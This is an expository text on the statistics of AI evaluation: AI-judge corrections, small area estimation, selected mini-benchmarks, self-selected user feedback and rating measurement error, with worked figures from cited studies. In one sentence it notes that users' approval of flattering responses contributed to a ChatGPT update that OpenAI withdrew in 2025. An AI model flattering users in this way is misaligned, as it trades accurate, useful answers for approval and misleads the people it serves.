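The difference estimator is unbiased however bad the judge is, but a bad judge can make it less precise than an estimate from the human labels alone. The variance of y − f is the variance of y, plus the variance of f, minus twice their covariance. The judge therefore improves precision only if the covariance is more than half the variance of f. When the two sets of grades have the same variance, their correlation must exceed 0.5.

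A developer can avoid this loss by using only part of the correction. The generalized regression estimator starts from the human average and adds λ times the judge's average over the whole log minus its average over the sample, with the subtraction done first. A λ of 1 gives the difference estimator, and a λ of 0 leaves the human average unchanged. The best λ is the slope from a regression of the human grades on the judge's grades. In the example it is about 0.64, which moves the estimate to 4.3% and lowers the standard error to 0.58 points. Mozer shows that PPI++, a later version of prediction-powered inference, is the same estimator.

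A single correction can also mislead when a developer compares two models. Mozer describes the problem for experiments with a treatment group and a control group. If the judge's average error differs between the groups, a single correction computed from both cancels out when they are compared, and the bias remains no matter how many labels the researcher collects. For example, if the judge overstates Model A's pass rate by 3 points and Model B's by 1, a shared correction leaves a 2-point bias in Model A's favor. Computing a separate correction for each model removes this bias.

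Stratification and the difference estimator use the same information, so combining them may add little. Fogliato and colleagues found that once they had stratified by predicted accuracy, the difference estimator was almost exactly as precise as the ordinary weighted average. A developer can stratify before collecting labels or, if they have already labelled a simple random sample, apply the difference estimator afterwards.

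### Estimates for many small groups

A thousand labels are enough to estimate one overall failure rate, but too few to estimate a separate rate precisely for each of 40 kinds of task. With 25 labels per task, an estimated failure rate of 30% has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. Government statisticians have the same problem when a national survey reaches only a few households in each town, and they address it with methods called small area estimation.

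The standard method, which Robert Fay and Roger Herriot published in 1979 for estimating incomes in small places, is a compromise between two estimates. One is the group's own, from its own labels. The other is a prediction from a regression fitted to all the groups, using something known about each group, such as how earlier models did on it. The combined estimate is γ times the group's own estimate plus (1 − γ) times the prediction, where

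γ = σ²/(σ² + d)

Here d is the variance of the group's own estimate, and σ is how far true group averages typically lie from the regression.

Suppose a model passes 60% of 27 sampled questions of one kind, and the regression predicts 72%. The standard error of the 60% is 9.4 points. If σ is 6 points, γ is 0.29 and the combined estimate is 68.5%. With 270 questions and the same pass rate, γ would be 0.80 and the estimate 62.4%. The fewer labels a group has, the closer its combined estimate is to the prediction.

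The compromise reduces variance by introducing some bias. The bias falls mainly on groups that differ from what the regression predicts, and these may be the groups an evaluator wants to find. If the model really does fail unusually often at a task with a small sample, the method will tend to treat the high failure rate as chance.

#### The evidence from a benchmark

Kawano and colleagues compared these estimators on 9,324 questions of 34 types, taken from five benchmarks on the Open LLM Leaderboard. They drew 10% of the questions at random, estimated the accuracy of Microsoft's phi-4 on each type, and compared the estimates with its true accuracy, which they knew because they had its result on every question. They repeated this 100 times, with 932 questions in each sample, or about 27 per type on average.

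The experiment used three predictors of whether phi-4 would answer a question correctly. The answers of a model specialized in mathematics and those of a small general-purpose model were weak predictors. The share of about 2,200 earlier models that had answered the question correctly was a strong one. The table gives the root mean squared error over the 34 types, in percentage points.

| Estimator | Mathematics model | Small general model | Earlier models' success |
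|---|---|---|---|
| Sample average | 8.2 | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| Difference estimator | 10.6 | 10.5 | 7.4 |
| Generalized regression | 8.0 | 8.2 | 7.4 |
| Fay–Herriot, from the sample average | 7.8 | 7.2 | 6.7 |
| Fay–Herriot, from generalized regression | 7.5 | 7.1 | 6.1 |
| The same, also grouping types by benchmark | 7.2 | 7.0 | 5.9 |

With the strong predictor, the error fell from 0.082 to 0.059 on a scale from 0 to 1. Plain sample averages would have needed nearly twice as many labelled questions to do as well, since their error was 0.056 with 20% of the questions labelled. With either weak predictor, the untuned difference estimator was clearly worse than no correction. The weak predictors' correlations with phi-4's results were only 0.31 and 0.33, well below the rough threshold of 0.5. Tuning reduced λ to about a third, which removed the extra error.

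Pulling the estimates for all 34 types towards a common average, with no predictor, barely helped. The largest gains generally came from using each type's average prediction in the regression. For this purpose the small general model was more useful than the mathematics model, although the two were about equally good at predicting individual answers. The mathematics model did well on mathematics and badly on an instruction-following benchmark, so its averages were a misleading guide to which types would be hard for phi-4. Grouping the types by benchmark corrected much of this distortion.

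The strong predictor depended on records of thousands of models' results on these same questions, which a developer with a new benchmark doesn't have. The study also covers only one model. The intervals contained the true value 93% to 95% of the time, but these figures are averages over the 34 types, so coverage could have been lower for an unusual type.

#### PRISM as a deployed service

For a second test, Kawano and colleagues treated PRISM as traffic from a single service that sends each conversation to one of 21 models. They estimated the average user rating for each of the 63 combinations of model and conversation type (unguided, about values or controversial). A 10% sample contained 6,837 ratings, or about 108 per combination. A small language model, gpt-5-nano, read each conversation and predicted the user's rating on a scale from 1 to 100, at a total cost of about six dollars.

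The predictions had a correlation of only 0.40 with individual ratings but 0.93 with the group averages. With the predictions alone, the generalized regression estimator had an error of 2.42 rating points, only slightly below the 2.51 for the sample averages. The Fay–Herriot method lowered the error to 2.25. When the researchers also used facts about each response, such as its length, the error fell to 1.53. In the quarter of groups with the least precise sample averages, the 95% intervals narrowed from 15 points to 7. These groups also had the lowest ratings, so they are the ones a company would most want to examine.

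One of the added facts was whether the user had chosen that response over the alternatives. This was already strong human feedback, since users rated chosen responses 81.7 on average and the others 54.1. A service that shows one response at a time wouldn't have that information and should expect a smaller gain.

Grouping by model reduced the error when gpt-5-nano's predictions were the only extra information, but increased it once the researchers added the facts about responses. Researchers therefore have to find the best method for each dataset. Kawano and colleagues split the labels into five parts, computed each estimate from four of them and compared it with the sample average in the fifth. Because that average is noisy, the raw comparison overstated the chosen method's error fourfold. After they subtracted the noise, the reported error was 1.07 times the true one.

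*Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata, 2026) presents another way to share information between groups. The method uses labels from related tasks to recalibrate the predictions, then corrects each task's estimate with that task's own labels. Because this correction uses only the task's own labels, the method is better suited to an evaluator who worries that sharing information could hide an unusual task.

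### Random subsets and selected mini-benchmarks

Evaluators can also save money by running a new model on a small part of an existing benchmark. Several methods choose that part based on how earlier models answered. *tinyBenchmarks* (2024) reported that 100 selected questions, less than 1% of MMLU, were enough to estimate a model's accuracy on the whole benchmark with an average error under 2%. Its method groups questions that earlier models tended to get right or wrong together and picks one near the centre of each group. A similar method, Anchor Points, groups questions by how confident earlier models were in their answers.

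Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, measured how far apart two models' scores on a full benchmark must be for a small subset of its questions to rank them correctly at least 80% of the time. With ten questions from MMLU, the gap had to be 20 points for random selection and 12.5 for tinyBenchmarks. Anchor Points did best at this size, but no method could reliably rank models 3.5 points apart on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. With about 250 questions, random selection was competitive with the other methods, and all of them could distinguish models about 2 points apart.

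These limits matter most for models of similar size. Among 32 models with 8 billion parameters, 51% of pairs differed by no more than 5 points on MMLU-Pro, and no method could reliably rank such pairs with 25 questions. Anchor Points also did worst with 1,000 questions, because its groups became very uneven. Nearly half the groups contained a single question, while the largest tenth of groups held half the benchmark, so a few selected questions represented thousands.

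Selection methods rely on new models behaving like earlier ones. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, tested this with 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, allowing each method 50 questions per model. When the new models resembled the earlier ones, most methods beat the average of a random sample. But careful selection contributed little, since drawing the questions at random and fitting a regression to predict the full score reduced the error by 37%, compared with 42% for the best method.

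When Zhang, Dorner and Hardt used weaker models to predict the scores of stronger ones, no existing method consistently beat the average score on a random sample. A method they introduced did. It predicts the new model's result on every question from earlier models' results, then uses the random sample to correct the average prediction. This is a form of the generalized regression estimator and has the same protection against bad predictions. The gains were modest and shrank as the gap between the new and earlier models grew.

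*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) reports the same pattern. In its hardest test, on models stronger than any used to build the methods, the random average beat everything except the corrected estimator. Among similar models, the random average and the corrected estimator both did clearly worse than the selection methods. A team comparing slight variants of one model can reasonably use a selected mini-benchmark, but a laboratory testing its strongest model yet has good reason to draw items at random.

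The largest comparison, *Random Is Almost Enough?* (Ling, Zhong et al., 2026), used 70 benchmarks. On the 44 text benchmarks, keeping 10% of the questions gave an average error of 3.2 points with random selection, 3.3 with tinyBenchmarks and 6.8 with Anchor Points. Anchor Points can still rank models well despite large errors in their scores, because an error that raises two models' scores equally doesn't change their order.

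Random selection occasionally draws an unrepresentative subset. Because the same questions tend to be hard for different models, a subset that happens to be easy raises all their scores, and testing more models doesn't average out the error. Ling and colleagues therefore draw many random subsets, run a few cheap models on a larger pool of questions, and keep the subset on which those models' scores are closest to their scores on the pool. This reduced the average error on the text benchmarks from 3.2 to 2.7 points and made large errors rarer. Keeping the best of many draws slightly changes each question's chance of selection, so the usual margin of error no longer strictly applies. But the procedure is still random and fully specified, so an evaluator could estimate the new chances by repeating it many times.

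## Nonresponse and self-selected feedback

A developer can choose at random which conversations to examine, but can't control which users give feedback. Hired graders can check whether code runs or a date is right, but only users know whether a reply gave them what they wanted, and most leave without giving feedback.

Nonresponse takes a different form in each kind of feedback. With rating buttons, a user reads a reply and doesn't click. On a comparison site such as Arena, a visitor reads a pair of responses and doesn't vote. In a paid panel, people ignore the invitation, drop out partway or skip questions.

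### How often users leave a rating

Users usually click rating buttons on very few responses. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, examined nine weeks of logs from a coding assistant that Google's programmers use. They randomly sampled 372 people from those who had made more than ten requests. These people clicked thumbs up or thumbs down on about 200 of 36,000 turns (0.6%), and in about 2% of conversations.

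Meta received more feedback on BlenderBot 3, a chatbot it opened to adults in the United States in 2022. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) reports that 31% of users clicked to give feedback at least once, that 19% of conversations contained a click, and that users clicked on about 4% of the bot's messages. A response rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it counts users, conversations or messages.

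Feedback rates can be much higher where rating is part of the activity. *Neural Response Ranking for Social Conversation* (2018) reports that users scored fewer than half of conversations in the Alexa Prize, a contest for spoken chatbots, and quit the rest without giving a score. The French government's model comparison site, compar:IA, had collected over 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes by February 2026, or about 42 votes per 100 prompts (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, *compar:IA*, 2026). The share of conversations with a vote may be different, because one conversation can contain several prompts. The site reveals the models' names only after a visitor gives feedback, so curious visitors have a reason to vote.

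### When a low response rate causes bias

A result can be accurate even when the response rate is low. Suppose that 80% of a chatbot's replies satisfy the user, and that users rate 1.8% of replies whether they are satisfied or not. Out of 100,000 replies, 1,800 receive a rating, and about 80% of those ratings are positive, with a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points.

Nonresponse bias arises when the decision to answer is linked to the answer. Suppose 80,000 of 100,000 replies satisfy users, who click thumbs up on 1% of those and thumbs down on 5% of the rest. This gives 800 thumbs up and 1,000 thumbs down, a response rate of 1.8%. Only 44% of the clicks are positive, 36 points below the true satisfaction rate of 80%.

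Collecting more clicks reduces the margin of error but not the bias. With ten times as many replies, the developer would have 18,000 clicks and a margin of error of 0.7 points instead of 2.3, but 44% of the clicks would still be positive. A larger button that tripled both click rates would also leave the figure at 44%, because it depends on the ratio between the two rates. The bias can be large even when the response rate is high. If half of satisfied users and 90% of dissatisfied users responded, the overall response rate would be 58%, but only 69% of the ratings would be positive.

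Clicks from BlenderBot 3's real users can be checked, which is rare, because Xu and colleagues paid crowdworkers to judge samples of the bot's messages, including ones that no user had clicked. About 48% of the users' clicks were positive, while the crowdworkers judged 83% of all the bot's messages good. Nonresponse explains roughly 15 points of this 35-point gap, because users clicked on about 7% of the messages that crowdworkers would call bad and only 3% of those they would call good. As a result, the crowdworkers approved of about 68% of the clicked messages, weighting liked and disliked messages by their share of clicks, compared with 82.5% of the unclicked ones. The other 20 points come from disagreement between users and crowdworkers, who approved of over half the messages that users had marked as nonsensical.

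Developers can also infer satisfaction from what users write next. Nam and colleagues had a language model classify the mood of programmers' follow-up messages. It labeled about 8% of turns as positive or negative, over 13 times the rate of feedback clicks. But about 7% of turns were negative and only 1% positive. Frustrated programmers have to explain what went wrong to get a better reply, while satisfied ones can move on. The method also misses everyone who asks one question and leaves. Nam and colleagues recommend it mainly for finding conversations worth reading, and it is better suited to that than to estimating a satisfaction rate.

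### Missing at random and missing not at random

Whether a developer can correct for nonresponse depends on why the ratings are missing. Suppose a fifth of a chatbot's replies are about coding, and users are satisfied with 50% of those and 90% of the rest. The overall satisfaction rate is 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 90% = 82%.

Suppose first that users click on 5% of coding replies and 1% of other replies, whether or not they are satisfied. Coding replies are then overrepresented among the clicks, and only 68% of all clicks are positive. But the clicks still give the right rate within each subject, so the developer can weight the subjects by their shares of traffic and recover 82%. Statisticians call such ratings missing at random, which means that whether a rating is missing doesn't depend on the unseen answer once the recorded characteristics (here the subject) are taken into account. Some ratings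 can still be more likely to be missing than others.

Now suppose that, within each subject, users click on 1% of satisfying replies and 5% of the others. The ratings are missing not at random, because missingness depends on satisfaction even within a subject. Among replies with clicks, the satisfaction rate is 17% for coding and 64% for other subjects. Weighting by subject gives 55%, which is closer to the truth than the raw 48% but still 27 points too low.

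Recording more characteristics of users can make "missing at random" more plausible. If impatient people are harder to please and quicker to click, a measure of impatience would account for part of the link between dissatisfaction and clicking. Comparison sites often lack such information. For example, compar:IA requires no account and collects no demographic data, and Termignon and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out weighting its voters to match a wider population.

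Methods for ranking models can also depend on the assumption. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) presents one that lets the chance of a vote vary with the prompt and the pair of models. It assumes that votes are missing at random given the prompt, so that the votes cast on a comparison reflect what all visitors would have preferred. This would fail if visitors voted more often on Model A's wins because they were more obvious than Model B's. If each model gives the better response half the time, but visitors vote on 60% of A's wins and 30% of B's, A will win 67% of the votes.

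Nobody can test the assumption with the votes alone. Kawano and colleagues cite a 2008 result by Geert Molenberghs and colleagues that every model in which data are missing not at random has a counterpart in which they are missing at random and that fits the observed data equally well.

### Meng's identity

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng found a formula for how far a self-selected sample is from the truth. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derives it for the average of any sample, random or not:

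error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here f is the fraction of the population in the sample, σ is the standard deviation of the outcome across the population, and ρ is the correlation between the outcome and being in the sample, which Meng calls the data defect correlation.

The derivation takes four steps:

1. Give each unit an indicator R, which is 1 if the unit is in the sample and 0 if it isn't. The average of R over the population is f.
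2. The sample average of the outcome Y is the population average of R × Y divided by f.
3. Subtracting the population average of Y leaves the covariance of R and Y, divided by f.
4. A covariance is the correlation times the two standard deviations. The standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)), and dividing this by f gives √((1 − f)/f).

The identity is exact however people came to be in the sample, as long as their recorded answers are true.

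In a random sample, ρ differs from zero only by chance and is typically about 1/√N, where N is the population size. For 100 million conversations, that is 0.0001. Suppose users rate one million of them (f = 1%) and ρ is 0.005. The error is then 0.005 × 9.95 × σ, or about 0.05σ. A simple random sample of n ratings has a standard error of σ/√n, so about 400 random ratings would be equally accurate. This number is the effective sample size of the million ratings.

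Meng estimated that Donald Trump's supporters were slightly less likely than other voters to answer surveys before the 2016 US presidential election and report their choice truthfully. He put the correlation between supporting Trump and giving such an answer at about −0.005. At that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, would estimate Trump's support roughly as accurately as answers from 400 randomly chosen voters.

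The number of ratings matters less than the fraction of the population they cover. If ρ stayed at 0.005, a million ratings would be about as accurate as 4,400 random ones in a population of ten million, but only as accurate as 40 in a population of a billion. In the thumbs example, ρ is −0.12, and the 1,800 clicks are less accurate than two random ratings.

But the three terms in the identity can change together. In the thumbs example, tripling both click rates leaves the error at 36 points, because the correlation strengthens from −0.12 to −0.21 and offsets the threefold increase in f. Developers therefore cannot assume that ρ will stay fixed as they collect more feedback. Nor can they calculate ρ from the ratings alone, as Kawano, Vedensky and colleagues (2026) point out in *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation*. They need the true average or further assumptions.

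#### The vaccination surveys of 2021

Official counts of COVID-19 vaccinations let researchers check several large surveys against the true vaccination rate. One of these surveys was the COVID-19 Trends and Impact Survey, which Carnegie Mellon University ran with Facebook. It collected about 250,000 responses a week in the United States. In 2021, Valerie Bradley and colleagues compared it with the official counts and concluded that its 250,000 responses estimated the national vaccination rate about as well as 20 random responses would.

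In *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, Yang, Dempsey and colleagues (2023) found that the Facebook survey overestimated the US vaccination rate by a median of 16 percentage points between February and May 2021. A much smaller poll by Axios and Ipsos was off by about 1 point. In India, the Facebook survey's median error was 39 points, and its roughly 25,000 weekly responses were about as informative as two responses from a random sample.

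Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), two of the researchers who ran the US survey, replied to Bradley and colleagues in *Big data, big problems*. They accept that the survey overestimated vaccination, but argue that Meng's measure is too narrow to judge a survey. The measure counts the whole error as a result of who answered, although some people may have misreported their vaccination status. It also covers only the error in a population average, while the survey's purpose was to detect changes and compare places. A constant bias cancels out when researchers compare one week with the next.

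Reinhart and Tibshirani tested this by ranking the US states by vaccination rate. On 27 March 2021, when the survey ranked the states badly, a random sample would still have needed nearly 4,000 people to do as well. By summer it would have needed 15,000 to 20,000. Yang and colleagues later reached a similar conclusion about trends. They found that the US responses were as informative as about 10,000 random ones for estimating the weekly change in the vaccination rate, but only as informative as 15 for estimating the rate itself.

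The reply holds for short-term changes and rankings, but small errors in a trend can add up. The median error in the weekly US change was 0.7 points. Errors of that size in the same direction every week would total almost 10 points after 14 weeks.

Developers who watch their thumbs data for sudden changes rely on the same argument. If satisfaction fell from 80% to 70% and the click rates stayed at 1% and 5%, the positive share would fall from 44% to 32%. The developer would correctly see a decline, though not its true size. But if satisfaction stayed at 80% and dissatisfied users began clicking on 8% of replies, perhaps because the company moved the button, the positive share would fall to 33%, which would look almost the same on a dashboard.

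### An experiment with PRISM ratings

Kawano and colleagues used PRISM to test how much a modest link between ratings and selection matters. Participants in PRISM rated the responses they chose much higher than the ones they rejected.

The researchers sampled chosen responses at 0.54 times the rate of rejected ones, so rejected responses were about twice as likely to be labelled. They then estimated the average rating for each combination of model and conversation type as if the sample were random, and repeated this 100 times. With 5% of responses labelled, the correlation between a response's rating and whether it was labelled was only about 0.03 in magnitude. The resulting bias was typical of an online opt-in survey. Calculated from the sampling rates and average ratings, it was roughly 4 points on the 100-point scale.

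The bias persisted as the researchers sampled more labels, and the share of 95% intervals that contained the true average fell well below 95% because the intervals narrowed around the wrong value. With a bias of 4 points and a standard error of 2.5, only about 64% of intervals contain the true average. Halving the standard error would lower that share to about 11%.

Using an AI judge did not solve the problem. Prediction-powered inference estimates the judge's average error from the labelled responses, but the errors on those responses were unrepresentative. Participants rated chosen responses about 28 points higher than the others, while the judge scored them only about 5 points higher. The judge thus underrated chosen responses relative to the rest, and the sample contained too few of them to correct for this.

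Kawano and colleagues chose the twofold difference in sampling, so their experiment doesn't show how strong selection is on a real service. The BlenderBot 3 clicks suggest that a factor of two is realistic, since users clicked about twice as often on messages that crowdworkers judged bad as on messages they judged good.

### Why clicks alone cannot identify quality

A developer who suspects that dissatisfied users click more often can't correct for this from the log alone, because the log doesn't contain enough information to estimate the separate click rates of satisfied and dissatisfied users. In the thumbs example, users gave a thumbs up on 0.8% of replies and a thumbs down on 1.0%. All three rows below would produce those figures.

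| Replies that satisfy | Click rate when satisfied | Click rate when dissatisfied |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 5% |
| 50% | 1.6% | 2% |
| 20% | 4% | 1.25% |

The log gives only two equations for three unknowns, which are the satisfaction rate and the click rates of satisfied and dissatisfied users. The satisfaction rate times satisfied users' click rate is 0.8%, and the dissatisfaction rate times dissatisfied users' click rate is 1.0%. More data would make these two percentages more precise but would not show which row is right.

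In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) of Cisco add outside knowledge about how often people click. They tested this on UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 scored language models' responses. They counted scores of at least 7 out of 10 as satisfactory, which made the true satisfaction rate 62.5%, and simulated the clicks. Satisfied users clicked between 2% and 12% of the time, depending on the topic. Dissatisfied users clicked more often, by a factor that also varied by topic.

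The table shows how far each estimate was from the truth, in percentage points, as the researchers raised the maximum factor.

| Maximum factor | Raw share of positive clicks | Reweighted by topic | With outside knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 18.0 | 11.8 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 36.3 | 24.6 | 7.7 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 31.2 | 12.9 |

The paper's abstract gives the raw error as 25 to 43 points, but its detailed results put the low end at 2.5 points. With a maximum factor of 10, four statistical models without outside knowledge were off by 22 to 33 points. The model with outside knowledge did much better, except when satisfied and dissatisfied users clicked equally often. In that case, it made the estimate worse by correcting for a bias that did not exist.

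Morandi and Viswanathan's test was favourable to their method because the successful model assumed that satisfied users typically click about 7% of the time, the midpoint of the range in the simulation. With a maximum factor of 10, the model's 95% intervals contained the true value in all 50 repetitions, but they were typically 40 percentage points wide, which is the width that about two dozen random ratings would give.

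A real developer also needs a source for the outside knowledge. Morandi and Viswanathan suggest assuming that half of replies satisfy users. The developer then doubles the thumbs-up rate to estimate satisfied users' click rate, and divides thumbs down by thumbs up to estimate how much more often dissatisfied users click. They argue that this isn't circular, because the model allows a wide range around both values. In the thumbs example, however, this method gives a click rate of 1.6% and a factor of 1.25. Those are the values in the second row of the table of possible click rates, so the central estimate of the share of satisfying replies is the assumed 50%, while the true share is 80%.

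Morandi and Viswanathan also recommend checking the result against a small set of conversations that people have rated for quality. This is a stronger safeguard, as long as the developer draws the conversations at random.

### Asking a random sample of users

The most direct remedy is for the developer to pick conversations at random and ask those users for a rating. The choice must not depend on how the conversation went. For example, a request that appears only after a completed task would miss the failures. The developer also knows exactly which users it asked and how many of them answered, which it can't know with a voluntary button.

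Suppose the chatbot with 80% satisfaction asks for a rating in 5,000 random conversations. If 38% of satisfied users and 48% of dissatisfied users answer, the developer receives 2,000 ratings, of which 76% are positive. The error is 4 points, compared with 36 points for voluntary clicks. A direct request can weaken the link between satisfaction and answering by bringing in people who would never have looked for the button, but random selection doesn't remove that link.

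The developer can then follow up a random sample of the 3,000 who did not answer, perhaps offering payment. In this example, about 83% of the 3,000 were satisfied. If everyone in the follow-up sample answers, combining the two groups gives 0.4 × 76% + 0.6 × 83%, or about 80%. If some still refuse, the developer can calculate how much their answers could change the result. Without any follow-up, the developer could conclude only that between 30% and 90% of the 5,000 users were satisfied using the 2,000 ratings, or between 1% and 99% using the voluntary clicks.

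Random requests can still fail badly when the people who answer differ from those who don't. Meng observes that even a random design yields observations only from those who choose to respond. The Facebook vaccination survey invited a random sample of the site's active users every day. Yang and colleagues also examined a telephone survey in India with a probability-based design and about 2,700 responses a week. It overestimated vaccination by a median of 16 percentage points, so it was far more accurate than the Facebook survey but only as accurate as a random sample of nine people.

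Requests for ratings also interrupt people, and users who see them frequently may dismiss them or click anything to make them disappear. Requests inside a product cannot reach people who have stopped using it. They also do not correct errors in the ratings themselves, such as users' approval of flattering responses, which contributed to a ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

Voluntary feedback remains useful alongside a random sample. A thumbs down with an explanation can reveal a fault that nobody thought to test for, and thousands of clicks can help train a model to predict which conversations went badly. The developer can then use ratings from the random sample to correct those predictions, with the difference estimator or generalized regression. Kawano and colleagues recommend combining large collections of flagged conversations with a probability sample to guard against selection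 bias.

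## Measurement error in ratings and scores

Suppose a company gets every user to rate every reply for helpfulness, from 0 to 100. The sampling frame is complete, everyone responds and no weighting is needed. The ratings can still be wrong, and they can also differ for reasons other than error.

| What happens | Example | Effect on the average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | A user gives a reply 60 today and would have given it 70 tomorrow | Largely cancels out |
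| Systematic error | The slider starts at 80, and users leave it too high | Remains in full |
| Accurate record of the wrong quantity | Users report correctly how pleased they were, but the company wants to know whether the advice worked | Remains, and asking again doesn't reveal it |
| Real disagreement | Some users like short replies and others like long ones | No error, but the average hides the split |

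A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Teams that collect ratings mostly check how often raters agree. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten people who had worked on such teams. They warn that agreement doesn't establish validity, since raters who follow the same bad definition of "harmful" can agree on wrong answers. Low agreement is also hard to interpret because it may come from careless raters, an ambiguous item or a real difference of opinion. Clearer instructions would help only with the ambiguity.

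### What repeated ratings can separate

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, propose a statistical framework that splits a rating into parts. For a numerical score, its simplest form is

rating = μⱼ + βⱼ + ρᵢ + δᵢⱼ + σᵢⱼₜ

- μⱼ is the true value for response j, as far as people share one.
- βⱼ is the error that everyone tends to make because the response is hard to judge.
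- ρᵢ is rater i's general tendency, such as leniency.
- δᵢⱼ is rater i's own lasting view of response j.
- σᵢⱼₜ is noise on occasion t, from tiredness or distraction.

If each person rates a response only once, we can't separate stable differences between raters from noise, such as a rater's mood that day. Suppose the scores for one response have a variance of 400 across raters. The company asks the same people to rate it again a month later, and the squared difference between a person's two scores averages 400. Both scores contain noise, so this average is twice the noise variance. The noise variance is therefore 200, half of the original variance, and the other half comes from stable differences between people. This calculation assumes that raters have forgotten their earlier scores and haven't changed their minds.

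If the same people rate many responses, the company can also separate each rater's general leniency from their views about particular responses. It can't separate μⱼ from βⱼ, however many ratings it collects, because ratings alone can't distinguish an error that every rater shares from the truth. To separate them, the company needs outside evidence, such as the results of running the code that raters approved.

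Chew and colleagues tried the framework on 500 pairs of sentences. Four raters had labelled whether the second sentence in each pair followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Two months later, the same raters judged everyone's labels and explanations without knowing whose they were, and accepted about 90% of them. On the log-odds scale of the statistical model, the variance was 1.16 between judges, 0.94 between sentence pairs and 0.23 for particular combinations of labeller and judge.

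Chew and colleagues conclude that the disagreement mostly reflects stable differences between people, but the evidence is more mixed. The sentence pairs varied nearly as much as the judges did, and four judges are too few to measure differences between people precisely. The researchers also acknowledge that two raters may keep agreeing because they use the same shortcut, such as looking for shared words.

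### Answers without a settled preference

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that developers have worked hard on combining people's preferences without checking that the ratings contain any. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback. The argument runs as follows:

1. Preference training assumes that each rater has a preference about the responses and that the task records it.
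2. People often answer questions on which they have no opinion. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to some political questions were only weakly related to the answers they had given earlier.
3. People also construct preferences while answering, from whatever the question brings to mind. They choose differently when they read that a treatment has a 90% survival rate than when they read that it has a 10% mortality rate.
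4. Raters understand the criteria differently. "Helpful" may mean informative to one and comforting to another.
5. Standard training treats all these answers alike, as preferences.
6. A reward model can therefore learn the effects of wording, layout and chance as if they were values, so developers should check what ratings measure before deciding how to combine them.

The survey evidence for the second and third premises is strong, but it comes mainly from abstract or unfamiliar questions. Choosing between two replies is often easier, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that raters probably have stable preferences when one reply is clearly better. They therefore looked for instability in data from AI rating tasks.

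Researchers found 683 cases in the PRISM dataset in which one participant had rated two nearly identical exchanges. In 136 of them, the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100, and in 44 of those, the prompt, response and model were identical. One participant scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes (answers with no preference behind them) and 14 as constructed preferences.

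Non-attitudes made up 57% of cases that the researchers had already selected for inconsistency, so the figure is weak evidence of how common they are among all ratings. PRISM participants also rated responses side by side, so they might reasonably give a plain greeting 100 next to poor replies and 50 next to better ones.

The other dataset, PluriHarms, has 100 people's ratings of how harmful various prompts are. For three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms. The same rater gave 0 to a request to maximize the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels and suppressing automatic shutdown. The rater may have had no stable view, or may not have realized that the second request was dangerous.

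Ghafouri and colleagues dispute the common view that rater inconsistency is noise that averages out. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of raters scored prompts as 13.2 points more harmful than the other half did, and removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. But harsh raters may look more consistent without being more thoughtful, because a rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to vary. Filtering out inconsistent raters would then remove some people for being lenient.

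Another reply is that training can already handle weak preferences. If a rater would pick response A in 75% of contexts, a reward model that learns a 75% chance is accurate. Ghafouri and colleagues agree when the variation comes from weighing relevant considerations, but object when the rater has no preference or when the choice depends on the order of the responses. A more complex reward model could include terms for such effects, but the developer would need repeated or reordered items to estimate them.

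Careless raters explain some of the inconsistency but probably not all, since Ghafouri and colleagues report that it persisted among people who passed attention checks. To limit cost, they suggest that developers repeat only a small subset of items. Their evidence justifies this, but it doesn't show how much unstable ratings harm a trained model, because they did not test whether filtering produces a better reward model.

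Repeating items also can't reveal the problem in the fourth premise, that raters may interpret the same word differently. Someone who always takes "helpful" to mean informative will give consistent scores. Developers can find such differences by interviewing raters about what they took the word to mean, or by testing whether groups with similar views overall answer particular items differently.

### How the task shapes the answers

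The layout of a rating task can change its results even when the items and definitions stay the same. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Annotation Sensitivity* with 3,000 Twitter posts. They recruited 917 people in the United States through Prolific and randomly assigned each to one of five layouts. Every post received three ratings under each layout, and all raters saw the same definitions of hate speech and offensive language.

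| Layout | Rated as hate speech | Rated as offensive |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| For each post, hate speech first, then offensive language | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| For each post, offensive language first, then hate speech | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| Hate speech for all posts, then offensive language for all | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| Offensive language for all posts, then hate speech for all | 31.8% | 59.0% |

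Raters were randomly assigned to layouts, so differences between the raters are unlikely to explain the differences in labels. The single screen requires the fewest clicks, and Kern and colleagues suspect that it is the most common design in practice. It also produced the lowest rates of both labels. A company that switched to separate screens could see its reported rate of hate speech rise by several percentage points with no change in what people post.

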